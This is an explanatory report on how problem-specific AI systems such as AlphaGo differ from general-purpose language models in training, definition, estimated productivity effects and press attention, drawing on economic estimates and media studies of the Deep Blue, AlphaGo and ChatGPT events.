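# Problem-specific and general-purpose AI: why advances in each affect society differently

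## What makes an AI system problem-specific or general-purpose

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ greatly in how many tasks they can do. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, can only play that board game. It cannot play shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that it cannot think of a joke. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a contract and then find a bug in a computer program without being rebuilt in between.

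AlphaGo is a problem-specific system because its developers built and trained it for one task, playing Go. Systems built for a small family of closely related tasks are also problem-specific. Many writers call both kinds narrow or task-specific. A language model is a general-purpose system because its developers trained it without a single end task in mind and it can competently do many different tasks. A trained system's breadth is the range of different tasks it can do.

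A common view in AI forecasting combines two claims. The attention claim is that leaps in problem-specific systems draw the headlines, where a leap is an advance much larger than the previous trend on the same measure would predict. The economic claim is that gains in general-purpose systems drive economic change. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. If newspapers gave a new chatbot as much space as they gave AlphaGo, that would be evidence against the attention claim but would not affect the economic claim. The economic claim would be in doubt if most of the money AI has earned came from systems that only pick advertisements, regardless of press coverage. The claims are also hard to compare because one is about leaps and the other is about gains of any size. A sudden result in Go and the steady improvement of chatbots differ in suddenness as well as breadth, so anyone comparing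 their effects may attribute a difference to the wrong factor.

### How training produces the difference

Most problem-specific systems learn from labelled examples. To predict which borrowers will repay a bank's loans, for example, developers gather old loan applications, turn each into a list of numbers (such as income and existing debts) and attach the known outcome. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers build task-specific systems almost exclusively with this method, called supervised learning, and hope the model will also be right about cases it has never seen. To screen job candidates instead, they would normally start again with new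 data and a new model.

Game programs can learn without labelled examples, but they still have a single target. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. They scored each finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the network's weights to predict that score from the board position and to favour the moves that its look-ahead search had favoured. Because every adjustment was aimed at playing one game, the network could not have learned anything about contracts.

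Developers train language models differently, by hiding some of the words in ordinary text and having the model fill them in. For most chatbots, the hidden word is always the next one. This is called self-supervised training because the text itself supplies the right answers. Nobody has to label the data, so developers can use enormous datasets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

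Learning to fill in blanks produces many skills because the blanks occur in all kinds of text. A model can guess a word missing from a lease more easily if it has learned something about leases. Guessing a missing symbol in a computer program depends on knowing what the program does, and guessing a missing word in a French textbook depends on knowing some French. One training target therefore teaches the model many abilities that the developers never listed. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an internal representation of text, which the model can use for tasks it was never specifically trained for. They leave open whether that representation captures meaning.

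Developers then train the resulting base model further. They may use a smaller specialised dataset (Bengio and colleagues give the example of radiological images), reward answers that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues do not consider a model problem-specific even if it has been heavily tuned for X-rays, because tuning modifies a working model that still relies on the same broad representation. This is a reasonable way to classify models, although a hospital that buys the X-ray model may still be getting a tool for one job.

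Training also determines how easily anyone can tell how good the resulting system is. The bank can keep some old loans out of training and count how often the model is right about them. A language model has no such built-in target, so evaluators write collections of test questions, called benchmarks, to stand for abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues think the link between benchmark scores and performance on real tasks is often quite tenuous. This bears on the attention claim because a leap is visible only against a trend on some agreed measure, and a problem-specific system usually comes with one, such as whether it wins a game.

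### The breadth of a method, of a system and of its uses

People apply the word "general" to a training method, to the system it produces, and to the uses of that system. One of these can be general when another is not, as with AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, the same network architecture and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, and in each game the resulting system beat the leading program they tested it against. The training method is general because people can reuse it on many problems, although the developers had to design the network's inputs and outputs around each game. But the researchers trained "a separate instance" for each game, and a network trained for Go cannot play chess. *Learning to Play* therefore treats AlphaZero as three almost identical systems, each with its own speciality.

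Older chess engines were also narrow in method. Human experts wrote and tuned the features the program used to evaluate positions, and adapting that work to another problem took a great deal of effort. General game players, by contrast, are programs that read the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and then play it, so one program can play many games. None of them comes close to AlphaZero's strength, so among game programs, at least, greater breadth has meant weaker play.

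A system's range of uses is also separate from whether it is problem-specific or general-purpose. A firm can use a general-purpose model only to answer customers' questions about parcel deliveries. Encryption software does one thing, but banks, shops and messaging services all depend on it. A problem-specific AI system could in principle be used just as widely.

A forecaster who confuses a method with the systems built from it can misjudge what progress to expect. When a general method produces a system that masters another game, that is evidence that more problem-specific systems will follow, perhaps quickly and cheaply, but much weaker evidence that any one system will soon do many jobs.

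### Definitions by training, by tasks and by services

Wang and colleagues define a general-purpose system by how its developers made it. The developers trained it with self-supervision, usually gave it billions of parameters (also called weights), and, most importantly, did not train it for any specific task beyond what self-supervision requires. One can apply this definition as soon as training ends, before anybody knows what the system will be good at, which is an advantage. But it can include systems that are not very versatile. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by self-supervision but does not produce fluent new text, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a difficulty.

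Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI by its performance, as AI that can perform a variety of tasks and is not specialised for one function or domain. Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results, classifying species of animals or playing chess. This distinction fits the economic claim more closely, since an employer cares about what a system can do and very little about how it came to do it. Applying it still requires someone to decide what counts as one task.

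Classifying an AI system as problem-specific or general-purpose is difficult because the answer depends on how its use is described. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) consider a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as social media, translation, or predicting the next piece of text. The model looks very general under the broadest description and very specialised under the most detailed. They propose counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By this measure, a firm that sells one service is specialised even if it has accountants, lawyers and a sales force, and so is a content recommender with trillions of parameters. They acknowledge that the count is not fully rigorous, because one function can be much broader than another. For example, a chatbot's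 single text box could be counted as one function, even though users can type thousands of different requests into it.

All of these definitions classify AlphaGo as problem-specific, but they differ on systems such as a translation app that runs on a general-purpose language model. The app is general-purpose if judged by the model's training. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the previous edition of the survey, also classifies it as general-purpose, because it explicitly counts any system that runs on a general-purpose model as general-purpose. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would have to call the app specialised, because its users can ask for only one thing. The classifications differ because some are based on the model's abilities and others on the service being sold. The model's abilities seem the better guide to how it could affect the economy, but measuring its effects so far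 requires looking at what people actually use. The European Union's AI Act mentions both self-supervised training and a wide range of tasks in its legal definition.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that a leaked document from OpenAI and Microsoft treated a system as "general" if it generates hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. They observe that by this standard Aladdin, the trading algorithm of the investment firm BlackRock, would be much more general than language models, and Google's advertising system AdSense probably would be too. This definition is useless for testing the economic claim because it assumes that breadth and economic weight are the same thing.

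### Breadth as a matter of degree

Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, fall between AlphaGo and a chatbot. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules but cannot write a letter. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless list it as general-purpose, alongside language models, image generators and robot controllers, because people can adapt models like it to a variety of tasks. These include predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind, and designing ring-shaped chains of amino acids called cyclic peptides. A year earlier, Bengio had stated that a system confined to one field, such as structural biology, still counts as general-purpose if it can do many "sufficiently distinct" tasks there.

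This is hard to reconcile with the statement in the 2026 edition that general-purpose AI is not specialised for one domain. It is also unclear how different tasks must be to count as "sufficiently distinct". A biochemist would see working out how two proteins interact and finding where a drug might bind as different jobs, while an economist might count both as pharmaceutical research. It seems better to treat breadth as a matter of degree, with problem-specific and general-purpose at the two ends of a scale. AlphaFold 3 is far broader than AlphaGo and far narrower than a language model. Its effect on the economy does not depend on which label it gets, but may well depend on how many industries have a use for protein structures.

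A system can count as general-purpose even if it fails at many cognitive tasks, so it does not have to be artificial general intelligence. That term has no agreed definition, but it usually refers to a possible future AI that matches or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

### General-purpose systems and general-purpose technologies

Economists use the similar term "general-purpose technology" to mean something different from general-purpose AI. It refers to a technology that spreads widely through the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Economists often trace the idea to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Electricity is the usual example. It reached factories, offices and homes, engineers kept improving generators and motors for decades, and other people invented refrigerators and radios to run on it.

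An ordinary innovation may raise the growth of labour productivity (output per hour of work) while firms are adopting it, but the effect fades once the market is saturated. Baily and Kane (2026) explain that the effect of a general-purpose technology lasts much longer because continual improvement and knock-on inventions start the cycle again.

An AI system can be general-purpose without being a general-purpose technology. The system is general-purpose if one trained model can do many kinds of task. But even if a model can do thousands of things, its developer may never release it, it may cost more to run than the work is worth, or it may make mistakes too often for firms to reorganise around it. In any of these cases it does not spread, and few people will invent anything that builds on it. The system is also a single model, which developers may update for a while but eventually replace.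 If anything in AI is a general-purpose technology, it is the whole succession of models together with the chips and software around them.

A general-purpose technology does not have to consist of general-purpose systems, either. The electric motor in a washing machine, for example, does one job. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, where GPT means general-purpose technology, Bresnahan (2024) describes the early commercial applications of AI as "narrow but extremely profitable". Bresnahan thinks comparable uses throughout the economy would bring a growth boom but would require some new innovations. A general method could produce one problem-specific system after another, for advertising, then freight, then insurance, until AI became a general-purpose technology without any single system of great breadth. The economic claim would then be false. Establishing it therefore requires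 evidence about which AI systems are changing the economy, as well as evidence that AI as a whole is doing so.

Most of the recent evidence concerns generative AI, the models that produce text, images and code, many of which are general-purpose systems. Baily and Kane find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all three features of such a technology: adoption is high and growing, companies are developing related products such as search tools and interfaces for coding assistants, and the core models are improving rapidly. They also find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so the case for wide diffusion rests partly on how fast adoption is growing.

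## Why breadth matters for economic effect: a worked calculation

A system that can do more kinds of work can lower costs in more of the economy. This is the main economic reason to expect larger effects from general-purpose systems than from problem-specific ones, and economists have a simple formula for putting a number on it. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the formula to recent advances in AI, and other economists have since reused it with different inputs. It estimates the gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it:

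gain ≈ share of GDP in tasks AI could affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of value added

The first term measures breadth, the second measures adoption, and the third measures the depth of the labour saving. The fourth converts that into a saving on the whole task, because most trials of AI at work measure how much of a worker's time it saves, but a task also uses equipment and buildings, which cost as much as before.

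### Why a saving counts in proportion to spending

The formula rests on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a country spends 2% of its income on bookkeeping, and new software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 10%. The same books now cost 1.8% of income, which leaves 0.2% to spend on something else. Productivity has risen by about 0.2%, which is the 10% saving multiplied by the 2% of income it applies to.

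A saving on an essential task counts for no more than this. Firms already spend on each task up to the point where another dollar there would do about as much good as a dollar anywhere else. Even a firm that spends little on payroll would soon have no staff if it could not run it, but if payroll becomes slightly cheaper, the firm gains only the dollars it saves. This reasoning assumes that the economy already uses its resources efficiently, and it is exact only for small changes.

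### The published estimates

In Acemoglu's calculation, AI could affect tasks that make up 20% of GDP, and using it would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of GDP. Labour is 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so a 27% saving on labour lowers their total cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. US productivity normally grows by about 1% a year, so AI would add roughly eight months of ordinary growth over the decade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu's current estimate is slightly lower, at 0.55%.

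In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula and got a gain ten times as large, 6.8% over ten years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, built a fuller model of the economy around a similar formula and ran it for three scenarios. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

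| Estimate | Tasks affected | Worth automating, or done with AI | Saving per task | Labour's share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% over ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% by 2030 |
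| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% by 2030 |

In the last three rows, the gains are not exactly the product of the inputs. Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), which the table shows as percentages, and their gains come from the full model. Also, their second input is the share of work that people actually do with AI, which can be smaller than the share for which using AI would be worthwhile.

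MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, compares the inputs. Aghion and Bunel's figures are 3 times Acemoglu's for tasks affected, 2.2 times for tasks worth automating, and 1.5 times for the saving. Labour's share hardly differs. Breadth is therefore the largest source of the tenfold gap, but it accounts for only a factor of three.

The two breadth figures come from different ways of deciding what AI could affect. The 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who asked which tasks in each job a language model could greatly shorten. Aghion and Bunel took the 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities a job requires. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60% is a share of tasks, not of GDP, but assume that the two shares are similar. Their result depends heavily on that assumption, since putting 20% back into their calculation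 would cut their estimate from 6.8% to 2.3%.

Both adoption figures start from Svanberg and colleagues' finding that, at the prices of the time, AI would pay for itself in 23% of the computer-vision tasks they examined. Acemoglu used that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel object that computing keeps getting cheaper, and estimate that a 22% annual fall in its cost would raise the share to about 50% in ten years. Their correction seems fair, although neither figure comes from evidence about language models.

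Acemoglu estimated the saving per task by averaging a 40% gain among analysts and a 14% gain among customer-service staff. Aghion and Bunel used 25% for the customer-service staff, because the staff's gains grew after the first month. They also added a trial in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrowly defined. There is some reason for caution because the evidence comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes in a review of this research.

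Aghion and Bunel's ranges for the inputs give between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the gains separately for 65 American industries and arrived at up to 0.9 points. They found the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work.

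The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues cover about six years, so their totals are not directly comparable with the ten-year ones. MIT Stone Center converts them to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. The "substantial" scenario's 0.51 is below Aghion and Bunel's 0.68, but its yearly gains are larger towards the end, with productivity growing by 2.3% in the twelve months to the start of 2030, against 1% without AI. GDP rises by more than productivity in the three scenarios (1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4%) because firms respond to AI by investing in more capital.

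From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the share of tasks affected (breadth) grows by a factor of 2.5, the saving (in logarithms) by 2.7 and the use of AI by 3. Multiplied together, these make the gain about 20 times as large. Breadth contributes the least here, but it contributes the most to the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

### A tool that does one job

The formula works equally well for a problem-specific system. Imagine a tool that does nothing but process insurance claims. Suppose that this work is worth 0.1% of GDP, that the tool halves its labour cost and that every insurer adopts it. These figures are illustrations and do not describe a real product. With labour's share at 0.535, the gain is:

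0.001 × 1 × 0.50 × 0.535 = 0.00027, or about 0.027%

This gain is a twenty-fifth of Acemoglu's estimate for AI in general, even though the tool has perfect adoption and saves nearly twice as much per task. To match that estimate, the tool would have to halve the labour cost of tasks worth about 2.5% of GDP, and to match Aghion and Bunel's, about a quarter of GDP. Even if the tool cut the labour cost of processing claims to zero, the gain would only double, to 0.054%. The strongest argument for the economic claim in this formula is that a problem-specific system soon runs out of costs to save.

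A broad system can still do less for productivity than a narrow one, because breadth raises only the first term. Suppose a general-purpose model could help with tasks worth 20% of GDP, but people use it for only 1% of that work and it saves them 10% of the labour cost. The productivity gain is 0.011%, less than half the gain from the claims tool. These figures are also illustrative.

The real figures for 2026 are better than that but still low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks, and that 10% of that work was done with AI. With their estimates of the saving, the formula gives a gain of 0.25% to 0.4% so far, which is consistent with Carollo and colleagues' finding that the effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small. A problem-specific tool that halved labour costs across tasks worth roughly 1% of GDP could match this gain. A few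 very successful specialised systems could therefore have rivalled general-purpose AI up to now, but doing so in 2030 would be much harder if anything like the substantial scenario comes about.

Twenty-five tools like the claims tool would also match Acemoglu's estimate, because the formula gives the same answer for many specialised systems as for one broad system with the same total savings. A general method for building specialised systems cheaply could produce them. But the calculation leaves out the cost of building, selling and maintaining each tool. A firm that already pays for a general-purpose model can try it on a small job without commissioning a new tool. Breadth may therefore help adoption indirectly, especially for the many tasks too small to justify their own product.

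Estimates differ most in how large a saving they assume on each task. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's result with Anthropic's estimate, which is based on records of how people use its model Claude. Anthropic's estimate is between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's. Its conversation data imply that Claude cuts the time a task takes by about 80%. Korinek and colleagues, also writing for Anthropic, start from much smaller savings based on field trials and leading firms. Using the smaller savings seems more prudent, because time saved within a conversation leaves out the work of checking the answer and putting it to use.

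*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps the share of tasks at 19.9% but projects that better models will raise productivity on them by 175%. Multiplying these figures by a labour share of 57% gives a total gain of about 20%. The calculation has no separate term for adoption, and it uses the productivity increase where the formula calls for a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who gets 2.75 times as much done cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64%, which would make the total gain about 7%. That is still more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate, with the same share of tasks.

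### What the formula omits

The formula covers only cheaper ways of doing work that people already pay for. It gives new products no weight because nobody was spending money on them beforehand. Yet new products are a large part of what makes a general-purpose technology valuable. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, count ChatGPT as a knock-on invention because it gave the public a conversational way to use models that had previously required a Python program or a specialist website. They also count coding assistants and AI agents that handle medical paperwork. An estimate based on 2020 spending would have left out all of these.

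AI can also speed up research. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains from cheaper production to stop once every firm has adopted AI, whereas faster discovery could raise the growth rate permanently. Korinek and colleagues do include research in their model and find that it adds little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI, partly because physical work, such as running experiments, slows research and partly because ideas take decades to accumulate. They call the result a likely lower bound, since in their model better research does not lead to better AI. The omission matters for problem-specific systems too, because a scientific tool may be worth far more than scientists used to spend on the task it does.

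Bottlenecks, by contrast, reduce the gain. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but the two sides still need a month to negotiate, the deal takes about a month. When tasks depend on one another, making some of them very cheap shifts spending towards the others, so further savings on the cheap ones matter less and less. Korinek and colleagues assume fairly strong dependence of this kind, which in their substantial scenario lowers the gain from AI's direct effect on production from 3.2% to 2.9%.

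Strong dependence between tasks should favour broad systems over deep ones. As another illustration, suppose one system cuts costs by three-quarters on tasks that make up 10% of spending, and another cuts costs by half on tasks that make up 20%. If each task's share of spending stayed the same, both systems would raise productivity by about 15%. With the dependence that Korinek and colleagues assume, the first raises it by about 11% and the second by about 13%. The simple formula may therefore understate the advantage of breadth when savings are large.

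Economists disagree about how much bottlenecks will matter. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

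The formula also doesn't show who receives the gains. It gives the same result whether AI replaces a worker or helps that worker do more, as long as the cost falls by the same amount. In the extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been, and wages in all other jobs are 34% higher.

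Korinek and colleagues also rerun the substantial scenario with the same breadth, adoption and savings but worse conditions for workers: AI replaces people more often, no new tasks appear for them, displaced workers find it harder to change occupation, and capital is slow to expand. GDP is still 7.2% higher than without AI. Labour income, which rises slightly in the original scenario, falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

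Finally, some effects of AI never appear in GDP. If a system makes fraudulent messages cheaper to write, GDP doesn't subtract the victims' distress, and banks' extra spending on security can even raise it. Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their model, along with the value of AI at home, such as free help with a child's homework, which GDP largely misses. These missing effects are both good and bad, and they need not be proportional to a system's breadth. A specialised system that chooses what a billion people see each day could do a great deal of harm or good while barely changing the cost of any task.

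## Why the chess and Go matches became world news, and how ChatGPT compares

In May 1997, world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a six-game match in New York to Deep Blue, a computer IBM had built for chess, by 3½ points to 2½. In March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in Seoul. Each machine could only play its own game, a skill hardly any employer pays for. Yet over 200 million people watched the Seoul match, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). Demis Hassabis runs DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, and gives no source for the figure, but even a fraction of that audience would be remarkable for computer science research.

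These matches are the best evidence for the claim about attention, but they were also staged events, and the staging may explain the attention better than the machines' narrowness does.

### What made the matches easy to report

News editors could plan for both matches. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, so the 1997 match was a rematch. In January 2016, the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) reported that Lee would play AlphaGo in Seoul in March, and that he was "confident that I can win, at least this time".

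Because the opponents were famous, readers could see what it meant for a program to beat them without understanding neural networks or even the rules of Go. By contrast, if a language model's score on an exam rises from 60% to 70%, a reporter has to explain what the questions are, why they matter and whether ten points is a lot. The result in Seoul was also beyond dispute. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that all five games ended with one side resigning.

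The match lasted a week and had the suspense of a sporting event. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move, now famous as Move 37, that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Lee lost the first three games, then won the fourth.

AlphaGo's history offers a rough test of how much the staging of a match affected public attention. In October 2015 it beat a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, behind closed doors, and DeepMind announced the result the following January along with a paper in *Nature*. For researchers this was already the breakthrough, because no program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. The announcement made news, but the enormous audience came in March, when the opponent was more famous and people could watch without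 knowing who would win. AlphaGo had also become stronger in between, which makes the comparison imperfect, but a few months of improvement can hardly explain the difference in audience.

### How newspapers covered them

The Seoul match made the front page of the *New York Times*. People in China also followed it intensely, and newspapers there were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as no threat.

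*Competing fantasies of humans and machines* (Lewis, 2017) examined how the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* covered three contests: Deep Blue's match, AlphaGo's match and the 2011 victory of IBM's Watson over two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Lewis found that the newspapers presented the contests as ideological battles between humanism and technological superiority, with small differences in their coverage. This fits the idea that a contest gives reporters a ready-made story. But Lewis studied only contests, so the thesis cannot show whether they got more coverage than other advances in AI.

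Porlezza (2019), in *Between Dystopia to Euphoria*, sorted 105 articles from six American, British, Swiss and German outlets by their main frame, the angle from which an article presents its subject.

| Main frame | Deep Blue (34 articles) | AlphaGo (71 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| AI and dystopia | 65% | 28% |
| Human against computer | 3% | 34% |
| Economy | 12% | 23% |
| Research into AI | 21% | 15% |

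Porlezza's newspaper samples don't reliably show that journalists had stopped fearing AI by 2016 and started to treat it as a rival, because the samples start at different points in the two matches. The Deep Blue sample runs from 11 May 1997, the last day of the match, to the end of 2000, whereas the AlphaGo sample starts on the first day of play. The earlier sample therefore misses nearly everything newspapers printed while Kasparov was still playing, when a human-against-computer story would have been most natural. The economic frame is more relevant to this report. Sixteen of the 71 AlphaGo articles were mainly about economic benefits, although AlphaGo itself could provide almost none, so journalists were evidently using the match to write about AI in general.

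The longest record comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), which covers more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", paid three people to rate each one for optimism and relevance to AI, and then calculated the share of each year's articles that discussed AI. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period.

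Deep Blue's influence is visible in this record, where chess is among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles in 1995–1999, along with Mars and the Hubble telescope. But the amount of coverage, which was lowest in 1995, did not begin its steep rise until late 2009, twelve years after Deep Blue's victory and more than six years before AlphaGo's. Fast and Horvitz are unsure what caused the rise, but they note that it followed a revival of neural networks in speech, language and vision, and a front-page story about a meeting at which AI researchers had discussed the field's long-term future. Their data end a few months after AlphaGo's Seoul match, too early to show whether it had a lasting effect.

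Games were not the main subject of AI coverage even in the years around AlphaGo. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found that business and technology dominated AI coverage in five American newspapers between 2009 and 2018. The media researcher Hannes Cools and co-authors found articles on AI and automation most prominent under work, art and education. By 2024, contests between people and machines were no longer among the main themes. Williams (2025) analysed 300 randomly chosen articles from the three newspapers Lewis had used and identified eight dominant frames, including a possible AI bubble, misinformation, jobs and the environment. The matches seem to have produced only brief peaks in coverage.

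### GPT-3, a broad advance without a finish line

In mid-2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write passable prose after seeing a few examples of what the user wanted. It could do a much wider range of tasks than AlphaGo, but it had no opponent to beat and no final game. Most people also had no easy way to try such a model until ChatGPT came out.

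The evidence that the general public paid little attention to GPT-3 is indirect. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) found that Google searches for "large language models" registered only from late 2021, more than a year after GPT-3. This is a weak measure, because people curious about GPT-3 would probably have searched for its name. News coverage of AI as a whole may also have been shrinking at the time. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites research by Nguyen and Hekman showing that reporting on AI in leading English-language outlets declined after 2018.

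A direct count of GPT-3's news coverage in 2020 should be possible. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers 24,827 English-language articles about language models, published between January 2018 and November 2023, and "GPT" was one of the search terms. But the paper analyses trends over time only from November 2022 and gives no separate figure for 2020. GPT-3 probably drew a far smaller audience than the Seoul match, though how many articles it got remains unclear.

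### ChatGPT as a counterexample

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after it. Their abstract describes a tenfold rise in media attention, but their monthly average rose about 6.4-fold, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

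Some of that increase may come from how they found the articles. They used Google Search, which may favour recent pages, and one of their three search terms was "ChatGPT". They also left out sites that require a subscription, such as the *New York Times*. But these problems would have to be severe to account for all of a sixfold rise, and the rise was widespread. Forbes had covered AI more than any other site in the sample before the launch, and it published over six times as much afterwards. Only about 1% of Fox News's articles in the sample came from before the launch.

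ChatGPT also drew attention to other AI. At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. Even if three-quarters of all the later articles mentioned it, about 210 a month would not have, which is well above the earlier monthly total of 132. Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence rose from 15 to 100 but stayed at about 1.9% of the total, so growing interest in that idea does not explain the surge.

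Somebody who accepts the attention claim could reply that the press was reacting to a usable product, not to a gain in capability. The timing of the coverage partly supports this reply. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports 173 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in the last eight days of November 2022, 748 in December and 2,716 in February 2023, or about 22, 24 and 97 a day. Ryazanov and colleagues found an increase from the end of November, so the headline counts may understate the early reaction. But on these figures most of the growth came later, as people took up ChatGPT and rival companies responded. Xian and colleagues found a spike in articles about corporate technology in the two weeks beginning on 12 February, just after Google introduced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft relaunched its search engine Bing with OpenAI's technology.

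Image generators fit the same pattern, since they were also products that people could play with. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which produce pictures from written descriptions, became available for testing in July 2022, and reporters were soon publishing AI pictures of how celebrities might look in old age. Before ChatGPT's launch, such stories supplied more than a fifth of the sentences in which Ryazanov and colleagues found AI in a humanlike role, such as "thinking" something.

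However, ChatGPT's appeal as a product depended on what it could do. A free website for playing against AlphaGo would have interested mainly Go players. ChatGPT could attempt a pupil's essay, a lawyer's letter or a journalist's opening paragraph, so nearly everybody could test it on work they knew well. Ryazanov and colleagues think a sudden improvement in AI-written text plausibly explains why coverage turned towards text after the launch.

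ChatGPT's breadth also gave more kinds of journalists something to write about. Xian and colleagues' collection includes 2,710 articles on education, 1,925 on work, 1,043 on healthcare and 1,008 on politics. A Go program probably would not have given education reporters enough to write about for a year.

The reply therefore saves the attention claim only if an improved model counts as an advance and the release that lets people use it does not. With that restriction, the claim is of little help in predicting headlines. A better rule is that the public pays attention to advances it can judge for itself, whether by watching a contest or by trying a product. This rule favored problem-specific systems as long as general-purpose systems were hard to use. Developers of general-purpose systems can also report results on tests the public already knows. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it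 announced that the model had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass, whereas its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%.

This evidence doesn't show whether AlphaGo or ChatGPT attracted more attention overall, because a week's viewing figures and several months of article counts measure different things. Coverage of ChatGPT did last longer, because a match ends, whereas companies keep releasing new versions of a product.

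### What governments did after the Go matches

Attention can affect the economy by redirecting public and private money. If a government funds AI research because of the attention a Go program received, that is an economic effect that a calculation of cost savings would miss. South Korea and China are the usual examples.

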